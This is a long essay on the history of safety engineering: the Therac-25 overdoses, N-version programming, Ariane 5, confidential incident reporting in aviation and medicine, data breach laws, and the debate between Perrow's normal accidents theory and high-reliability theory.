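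The machine also displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. A sheet on the side of the machine described this one as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Such messages were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If the software classed an error as minor, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" to resume treatment, up to five times in a row. An operator involved in one overdose testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

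So the operator in Tyler pressed "P". The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

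Leveson and Turner, who call the user interface a side issue, are right that better messages would not have prevented the first burst of radiation at Tyler. But the "P" key allowed the second burst. The previous July, an operator at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, had pressed the key four times after the first attempt because the display kept showing "no dose".

The Therac-20 provides the clearest evidence that the missing hardware mattered, because it contained the same bug that killed two people in Texas. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the prescription triggered the bug. The older machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only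 a nuisance there.

### What AECL told the hospitals

Each hospital investigated more or less alone, and AECL's answers made this worse.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The suspected malfunction was not possible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Probably a faulty switch |
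| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | No malfunction could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Overdose impossible, perhaps an electrical fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Could not reproduce the error at first |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Hardware alone probably not to blame |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to American users telling them to check the turntable's position by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. The company could not reproduce the supposed switch failure, but it modified the switches anyway and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Canadian regulators asked it to remove the option of simply pressing "P" after a dose-rate malfunction and to add an independent check of the turntable.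 AECL cut the number of retries from five to three and did not add the check at that time.

In January 1986, hospital staff in Yakima wrote to AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, about a patient with striped burns on her hip. They had already X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied in February that the machine could not have caused the burns and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury and received formal notice of a lawsuit from the Marietta patient. The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later wrote that AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement in safety was one reason they had not suspected the machine.

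A month later, according to the physicist at Tyler, AECL staff told him they knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25. The hospital looked for an electrical fault, found none and returned the machine to service on 7 April, four days before the second accident there. An accurate answer would very likely have made some difference.

The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, then found the bug by repeating the operator's keystrokes with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

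AECL's warning letter told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and it ordered AECL to notify customers again. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990. At a 1986 meeting, users complained that AECL had told them too little, and its representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours.

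The final accident, at Yakima, had a different cause. During set-up, the program used a counter to show whether the turntable still needed checking, and any number except zero meant that it did. The program added one on every pass, but the counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the mirror position. Fixing the Tyler bug would not have fixed this one. But AECL's quality manager said that the wider package of hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, which nobody had yet installed, would have prevented the accident.

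That package eventually included a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug," and they could not establish what caused the first three overdoses. Protection against only diagnosed bugs would therefore have left half the accidents unaddressed.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

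The circuit worked as a backup because it had nothing in common with the program. Some engineers hoped to get the same benefit from software alone. In N-version programming, which researchers first proposed in 1978, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of them produce. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct programs out of three can override a faulty one.

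John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the mistakes are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the results of a million tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in only about 1 per cent of tests. But in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and in two tests eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, that the model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

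Their counts imply that majority voting would still reduce failures about 19-fold, from about 700 in a million tests for an average single version to about 37 for an average trio. But a designer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected only about one failure in a million, and so would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Different versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers don't copy each other. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is tricky, that each version has a one-in-ten chance of mishandling a tricky input, and that no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 100 million inputs. But because the same inputs are tricky for both versions, both mishandle one in a hundred of those inputs, so they fail together once in 100,000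 inputs overall.

Defenders of N-version programming objected that the program was too small to represent real projects and that the programmers had not followed the disciplined process the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some proponents had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had limited their published conclusion to the particular problem they used, and had advised using the method with care, not abandoning it. A follow-up study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to specific faults and concluded that minor changes to how the programmers worked would not have greatly reduced the number of shared faults.

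The objections have some merit, because we cannot estimate how often versions of flight-control software would fail together from a small program written by students. But anyone who multiplies failure probabilities as if the versions failed independently must justify that assumption, and the experiment showed that having different people write the versions is not enough to justify it.

Cost also limited the use of N-version programming, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write code so cheaply. But these versions may not be independent, and several programs from the same model may well share more mistakes than those 27 students' programs did.

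### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board began work nine days later and finished its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), in five weeks. The report is unusually direct about what went wrong.

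Two guidance units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and if the active one failed, the main computer would switch to the other. In both units, a program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number exceeded that limit, and the resulting error stopped the backup unit first and the active unit less than a tenth of a second later.

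The units' specification required them to report any such error and shut down, and they did. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over. But both units had the same bug, so the requirement switched off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". A guidance unit cannot restart in flight, because its orientation is too difficult to recalculate, so shutting both down could not put the rocket in a safe state.

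When the active unit stopped, it sent out diagnostic data, which Ariane 5's main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. Fail-stop design requires other processors to recognise when one has halted and to have a replacement for it. Ariane 5's main computer misread the stopped unit's output and had no working unit to switch to.

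The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. That would clearly have been better on this flight, because the number that overflowed was not needed to steer the rocket. As a general rule it is riskier, because a plausible but wrong reading can also bring down an aircraft, as happened with the faulty sensors in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The receiving computer therefore needs an indication when a reading is only an estimate.

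The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It aligned the guidance unit on the launch pad, and on the earlier Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch sequence was different, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

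On Ariane 4 the number could not grow too large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. To limit the load on the processor, they left the other three unprotected, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

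Nobody tested the guidance unit on Ariane 5's planned trajectory. Full flight simulations used a software model in place of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the hardware already qualified. Early plans had included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with trajectory data from the flight, and the software failed in the same way.

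## Confidential incident reporting in aviation and medicine, from 1974

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. That altitude was safe only nearer the airport. A warning horn sounded when the aircraft was 100 feet above the ground (Werfelman 2024, Flight Safety Foundation). Six seconds later it sounded again, and the aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, in Virginia. All 92 people on board died.

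Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. An anniversary issue of NASA's safety newsletter CALLBACK reports that the airline told its own pilots what had happened, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines (NASA, 2026). Hospitals with Therac-25 machines were just as isolated a decade later, although in that case the manufacturer knew of other injuries and denied it, while the airline in 1974 seems to have hidden nothing.

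### What happens to a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but asked NASA to run it rather than collecting the reports itself. A pilot who descends too early has usually broken an FAA rule, and the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA researches aviation but neither enforces the rules of flying nor investigates airline accidents. The system opened on 15 April 1976.

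Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and her airliner climbs 400 feet too high before a controller notices. She describes the event in her own words on a NASA form. Most reports come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, but anyone may send one. An analyst who knows her branch of aviation reads the report and may phone her with questions, which would be impossible if she had reported anonymously. The analyst then removes anything that could identify her and keeps the details of the event. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries her name and posts it back to her as proof that she reported. Her account may be added to a public database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports.

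When a report describes a hazard that could be removed, such as a confusing taxiway sign, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible, but it cannot order a change. In February 2026 it sent 36 alerts, 13 of them about airports and 8 about air traffic control equipment or procedures. It has sent more than 8,150 since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA uses other reports in research studies and the newsletter.

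NASA now receives over 10,000 reports in most months and has received more than 2.3 million in total. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) puts the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics.

The first officer also gets some legal protection. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter for private pilots, reminds them that nobody can use these reports for discipline, with some exceptions. FAA regulations exclude accidents and criminal offences, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

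The FAA may still learn from the controller about a mistake that a pilot has reported confidentially. It can then record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if she meets its conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, so a pilot who deliberately flies below the minimum altitude to get home in fog does not qualify. It must also not have involved an accident, a crime, or a lack of qualification or competence. The pilot must have sent her report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

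The waiver probably affects what people report. A pilot who thinks a controller saw their mistake has a strong reason to write to NASA within ten days, while a mechanic who notices a badly written manual gains nothing by reporting it.

It is hard to tell how much safer the system has made flying. NASA says the system contributed to the development of collision-avoidance equipment and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during take-off, landing and other critical phases of flight. But NASA also concedes that "incidents and accidents prevented are unknowable". According to Werfelman, the TWA crash led to several reforms at once, including ground-warning equipment, clearer communication with controllers and confidential reporting, so nobody can say which of them prevented another such crash.

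### Investigators and blame

Accident investigation became more independent of the regulator at about the same time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also includes the FAA. A law signed in January 1975, a month after the TWA crash, made the NTSB fully independent.

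In the TWA investigation, a majority of the board concluded that the crew had descended too early because the FAA's air traffic control procedures were unclear. An investigator employed by the FAA would therefore have been judging colleagues. Victorian railway inspectors had a similar conflict of interest, since they approved new lines for the Board of Trade and then investigated the crashes on them.

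The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order changes. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply to them within 90 days. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so its conclusions about cause do not directly decide who pays. The drawback is that a regulator can reject good advice, as the railway companies did before 1889.

Confidential reports and independent investigations leave open the question of when an employer or a court should punish someone. Safety specialists call their answer a "just culture". A 2014 European Union regulation defines it for aviation as a culture in which organisations do not punish staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. One common test is whether another person with the same training might have done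 the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing this person does not remove the conditions that led to the mistake, and someone else could repeat it.

A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two almost identical vials has made an honest mistake, and the remedy is to change the vials. A nurse who comes to work drunk deserves discipline. It is harder to judge a nurse who skips the barcode check because the scanner keeps breaking and everyone on the ward skips it. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into medicine, would coach this nurse, fix the scanner, and reserve punishment for people who consciously disregard a serious risk. Internet companies later applied a version of this idea to their outage reviews.

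A hospital's promise not to punish honest mistakes depends on who decides which mistakes are honest, and it does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted a former nurse of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, an error she had promptly admitted. Prosecutors pointed to the warnings she had missed, and nursing organisations replied that the conviction would lead other nurses to keep quiet about their errors.

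### Hospitals after *To Err Is Human*

Medicine took up incident reporting in earnest after the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human* in 1999. According to PSQH's *Accelerate Improvement With Systems Approach and Culture of Safety*, the book estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. England set up a national reporting system in 2003, and Australia required every public hospital to have an incident reporting system by January 2005.

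Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight compared incident reports with other ways of finding errors, mostly reviews of patients' records. Neither method was clearly better. In an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors encouraged reporting, staff reports identified more preventable incidents than the records did, at much lower cost, and only the reports included near misses. In an English hospital, the records showed that staff had unexpectedly moved patients to intensive care or returned them to the operating theatre, but nobody had reported any of these cases.

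The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals did with the reports. Many hospitals had made local changes to fix problems. One had a second person check medicines as staff dispensed them, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. A cancer department in Chicago had two therapists stop and confirm the details before each radiation treatment, and reported fewer treatments of the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Stavropoulou and colleagues found little other evidence that reporting improved patients' outcomes or changed how hospitals were managed.

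These studies are weak evidence either way. The reviewers chose them for relevance and did not screen them for quality, and in many of them a hospital department described its own project. Some measured success by the number of reports. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales, for example, changed its staffing after reports showed when violence peaked, and reported incidents then fell over two years. Violence may well have fallen too, but reports would also have dropped if staff had grown tired of filling in forms.

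The best evidence on how much harm hospitals fail to record comes from auditors who did not rely on staff reports. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined the medical records of a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The reviewers identified 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded each one.

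HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals responded about 266 of the events and had missed 49 per cent of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear whether hospitals had recorded another 16 per cent, so the auditors could confirm records of only 94 events, about a third. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm.

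An earlier HHS OIG audit, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals missed 86 per cent of harm events among patients discharged ten years before those in the later audit. The improvement since then is less impressive than it looks, because the two audits counted different things.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
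| Patients harmed by their care | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events that hospitals missed | 86% | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| What counted as recording an event | An incident report | An incident report or other surveillance |

Reviews of medical records found 54 per cent of the 94 recorded events, and live patient monitoring found 40 per cent. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from methods that do not depend on someone deciding to file a report. The share of patients harmed hardly changed over the decade, although many things other than reporting affect it.

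Hospitals also broke mandatory reporting rules. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events externally, but they had reported only five. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to their states had contributed to patients' deaths. In one, the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The small sample gives only a rough rate, but the hospitals already had these events on file. Some staff had misread the reporting criteria, and others could not establish whether anyone had reported the event.

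### Forms without investigators

Recording an event achieves little if nobody follows it up. The auditors could trace what happened after 48 of the recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. When hospitals had not investigated, they often said the harm was a known complication or that they already knew the cause.

Macrae, in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals misunderstood the aviation reporting systems they copied. Advocates of reporting in medicine liked the example of a faulty orange wire, in which someone finds the fault in one aircraft and airlines everywhere soon check every aircraft of that type. The report may be brief and partly wrong, but reporting works in aviation because airlines have trained people to investigate and the industry acts on what they find. Hospitals built the databases without many of the investigators.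 Macrae compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets of past investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of them of only historical interest.

The number of reports supports this argument. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, England's system had collected over 4 million reports in about 15 years by 2018, while the American aviation system held roughly 1.25 million after more than 40. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the English forms took the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees working on nothing else. Falls made up about a fifth of the reports at one stage, and after thousands of reports of a common kind of fall, another is unlikely to teach anyone much.

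Defenders of reporting can answer that this is an argument for better follow-up and fewer forms. In a Dutch hospital, surgeons discussed reported complications at their own weekly meeting and could act on them directly. Stavropoulou and colleagues concluded that systems would work better with explicit criteria for what to report and with clinical teams in charge. England also created a national body, modelled on aviation accident investigators, to investigate serious failures in healthcare. It began work in 2017. These changes are sensible, though the review gives little direct evidence that they reduce harm.

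A second objection is that a count of reports has no denominator, meaning a figure for how many flights or treatments could have gone wrong. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites the physician Kaveh Shojania for this criticism. Even a denominator would not be enough, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. If one hospital files 500 reports a year and another of the same size files 200, the first may be more dangerous or its staff may be more honest. Yet *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that regulators in England used these reports to assess hospitals. Being assessed this way gives a hospital a reason to file fewer reports.

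The same problem arises in aviation. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate reporting programme for business aviation, received fewer reports. It suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that crews might be reporting less. AIN considered the second explanation more likely, because reports to NASA had stayed high. In its review, ACSF (2026), the foundation accepts that its data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

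That is a good reply to the objection, as long as people use the reports to find hazards rather than to measure how common they are. One account of the near miss at Mount Weather would have justified a warning to every airline, even without an estimate of how often crews made that mistake. Finding out whether flying or surgery is getting safer requires a method like that of the American audits, which took a representative sample of patients and checked all of their records for harm.

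The third objection is that confidentiality can protect people who have been careless. The answer is fairly convincing in aviation, where the protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and the FAA can still pursue a pilot with evidence from elsewhere. The report adds information that the pilot would probably not have volunteered without the promise of confidentiality. Anyone can also read about the events in NASA's database, because analysts remove the names and publish the accounts.

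Confidentiality in medical reporting often covers the event too. A 2005 US law protects the reports hospitals send to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse them, so the HHS auditors left them out of their count. Hospitals may report more freely as a result, but patients can't use the reports to choose where to have an operation. Governments drafting rules on AI incidents have since faced the same choice between candour and public scrutiny.

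### Telling the people affected

Data breach laws take the opposite approach. A company that loses customers' personal information must tell them. California's law was the first in the United States, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Supporters expected notices to reduce identity theft by prompting customers to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and by pushing companies to improve their security to avoid the cost and shame of a notice.

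Because states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by half-year, which gave 800 observations across the 50 states. In essence, they compared the change in complaints after a state's law took effect with the change over the same months in states that had no law yet. This removes the effects of fixed differences between states and of nationwide shocks. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and related laws.

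Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. They checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison, and found no such pattern.

The estimate is not very stable. An early abstract, posted to the BreachExchange mailing list, reported no statistically clear effect in data up to 2006. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, put the reduction at about 2 per cent with another year of data. Most states adopted their laws between 2005 and 2008, so the later data are more informative, but the estimate could change again.

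It is also unclear what the 6.1 per cent is a percentage of. The researchers could observe only total identity theft, and assumed that the laws affected just the part caused by breaches. If the total fell by 6.1 per cent and breaches caused at most 35 per cent of it, as they report, thefts caused by breaches must have fallen by at least 17 per cent.

Other weaknesses would make the laws look less effective than they are. People who receive a notice may watch their accounts more closely and so report more thefts. The laws also apply according to where the customer lives, so a company that tightens its security because of its customers in California protects its customers in Texas as well, even if Texas has no such law.

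*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers punish a company that has had a data breach. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American chain Home Depot, and a journalist broke the news that September. The researchers compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. The researchers found no such difference in the ten weeks or so after the news, and concluded that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

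Their data do not fully support that conclusion. The margin of error on sales was about 18 per cent in either direction, so the test could have missed a substantial loss. Visits were measured more precisely and are unlikely to have fallen by much more than 5 per cent, which suggests that most shoppers stayed. But the test covered only one company over a few months. Notices can also work without lost sales, because they are expensive to send and allow customers to cancel a stolen card.

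Disclosure seems to work better when the people who receive it can easily act on it. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found inspection scores rose and food-borne illness fell when restaurants had to display their hygiene ratings. Diners can avoid a poorly rated restaurant, but people whose bank details have leaked can only limit the damage. In Europe, where companies have had to report serious breaches of personal data since 2018, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) found very little evidence on whether this requirement achieves its aims. One researcher it cites argues that comparable studies there would need a central public record of breaches and identity fraud across EU countries.

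## The dispute over whether complex systems can be made safe, 1984 to 2011

Incident reporting rests on the hope that people who learn enough about past failures can prevent the next one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, argued that in some systems they cannot. He also argued that the usual engineering remedy, adding warnings and safeguards, makes a complicated system more complicated and may create new kinds of accident. Researchers spent the next three decades arguing about whether he was right.

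### Complex and tightly coupled

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry by Perrow, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble can spread between stages that look separate. An assembly line has simpler, "linear" interactions, because a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. The second is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and substitutes are hard to find.

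A dam is linear but tightly coupled. If the wall gives way, people understand what has happened but can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, budgets and timetables interact in ways nobody fully understands, but a colleague can take over from an absent teacher, and the dean can reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which puts it in the corner of Perrow's chart where he expects "system accidents."

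In a system accident, two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. Most accidents are simpler, and Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

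Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to run these systems, and he found no clear way to resolve it. Because they are tightly coupled, they need fast orders from the centre, where somebody can see the whole plant, but because they are also complex, they need decisions by the people closest to the equipment, who have the best chance of understanding an odd combination of small faults.

His examples of safety devices that backfired are persuasive. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) disagree with much of his theory but retell one of these examples in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

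Perrow recommended abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be more linear and less tightly coupled. He complained, for instance, that nuclear plants had no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top, where a power failure could cause an accident. In 2011 a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and for days the pool above reactor 4 was one of the main worries, although it turned out to have kept its water.

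### The view from the flight deck

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology and hardly ever failed. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a short, pitching deck among fuel and live bombs. The crews are young and mostly inexperienced, and nearly all of them move on within about 40 months.

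The researchers attributed the good results partly to constant training. Almost everyone on board was teaching one job while learning another, and veteran petty officers carried know-how from ship to ship. When the navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a steep formal chain of command, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck must halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards but do not punish a sailor for being wrong. According to The Field Guide, a website on psychological safety, the organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues argued that such habits change both complexity and coupling, because alert people understand more of the complexity and loosen the coupling by interrupting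 a process before it gets out of control. In one of their examples, a sailor received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool, although the report grounded every aircraft.

Dulac and colleagues reply that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. If loosely coupled systems are safe, that supports Perrow. Their argument is strong, but it leaves out the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the plant among the three organisations the group originally studied, and Perrow's chart puts nuclear plants firmly among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Still, one plant without a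 disaster is weak evidence, since nearly all nuclear plants have avoided one.

Dulac and colleagues also note that the sailor on deck can stop flights but not start them. In fail-safe terms, he can only move the operation towards its safe state, so a wrong call usually causes no more than a delay. The operators at Three Mile Island, who cut back the emergency water in good faith, had no such harmless option.

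Researchers also disagree about how to define a high-reliability organisation. Roberts once proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was tens of thousands. Nearly any organisation would meet that standard. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would meet it even if one crashed every month, because it would have about 30,000 safe flights between crashes. Roberts acknowledges the disagreement, and also that most of the research studies organisations chosen because researchers already think they are reliable. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether organisations with poor records train just as hard.

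### A bear in Duluth

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had much of what the high-reliability researchers recommend, including backup systems, strict discipline and leaders who dreaded an accident. Because no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war, Sagan looked for near misses.

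Scott Sagan found many near-accidents in the history of US nuclear weapons. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

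In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. The aircraft had been circling there as a backup to report whether the base still existed if communications failed. If it had hit the radar, American commanders would have lost both at once and might have mistaken the silence for a Soviet attack.

*Limits of safety*, Sagan's summary for a conference, gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be as safe as they hope. Adding backup devices often creates hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and the narrow interests of the people involved limit what the organisation learns. Sagan found that cover-ups had also kept lessons from spreading. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, and Perrow adopted the point about group interests as an extension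 of his theory.

How much this settles depends on whether one counts a near miss as a success or a failure. Someone who trusts the high-reliability research could say that the system worked, since the fighters stayed on the ground, and that the officer in the car showed the kind of initiative the Berkeley group had admired on carriers. That is partly fair, but he was making up for an alarm that nobody seems to have tested properly. The cover-ups are harder to reconcile with the research. *High reliability organizations* (2019) shows that Sagan drew one of his conditions for reliability, learning from near misses, from the high-reliability researchers' own work. Yet even an organisation with strong reasons to learn from them often did not.

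### Could any record prove Perrow wrong?

Critics of Perrow object that his theory is hard to falsify because he predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. If a complex, tightly coupled plant has a system accident once in 1,000 years of operation on average, a hundred such plants would average one accident per decade, but the chance of having none in a given decade is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Ten years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence against his theory. Thirty years without one, which has a chance of about 5 per cent, would be stronger evidence, but only if he had committed himself to that rate beforehand.

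The categories can also be adjusted to fit the outcome. An accident that does not fit the theory can be classed as a component failure, and a system without accidents can be classed as loosely coupled, which is roughly what Dulac and colleagues say about air traffic control. They may be right about that case, but testing the theory requires measuring complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that tried to do this, and he reports that it supported his theory.

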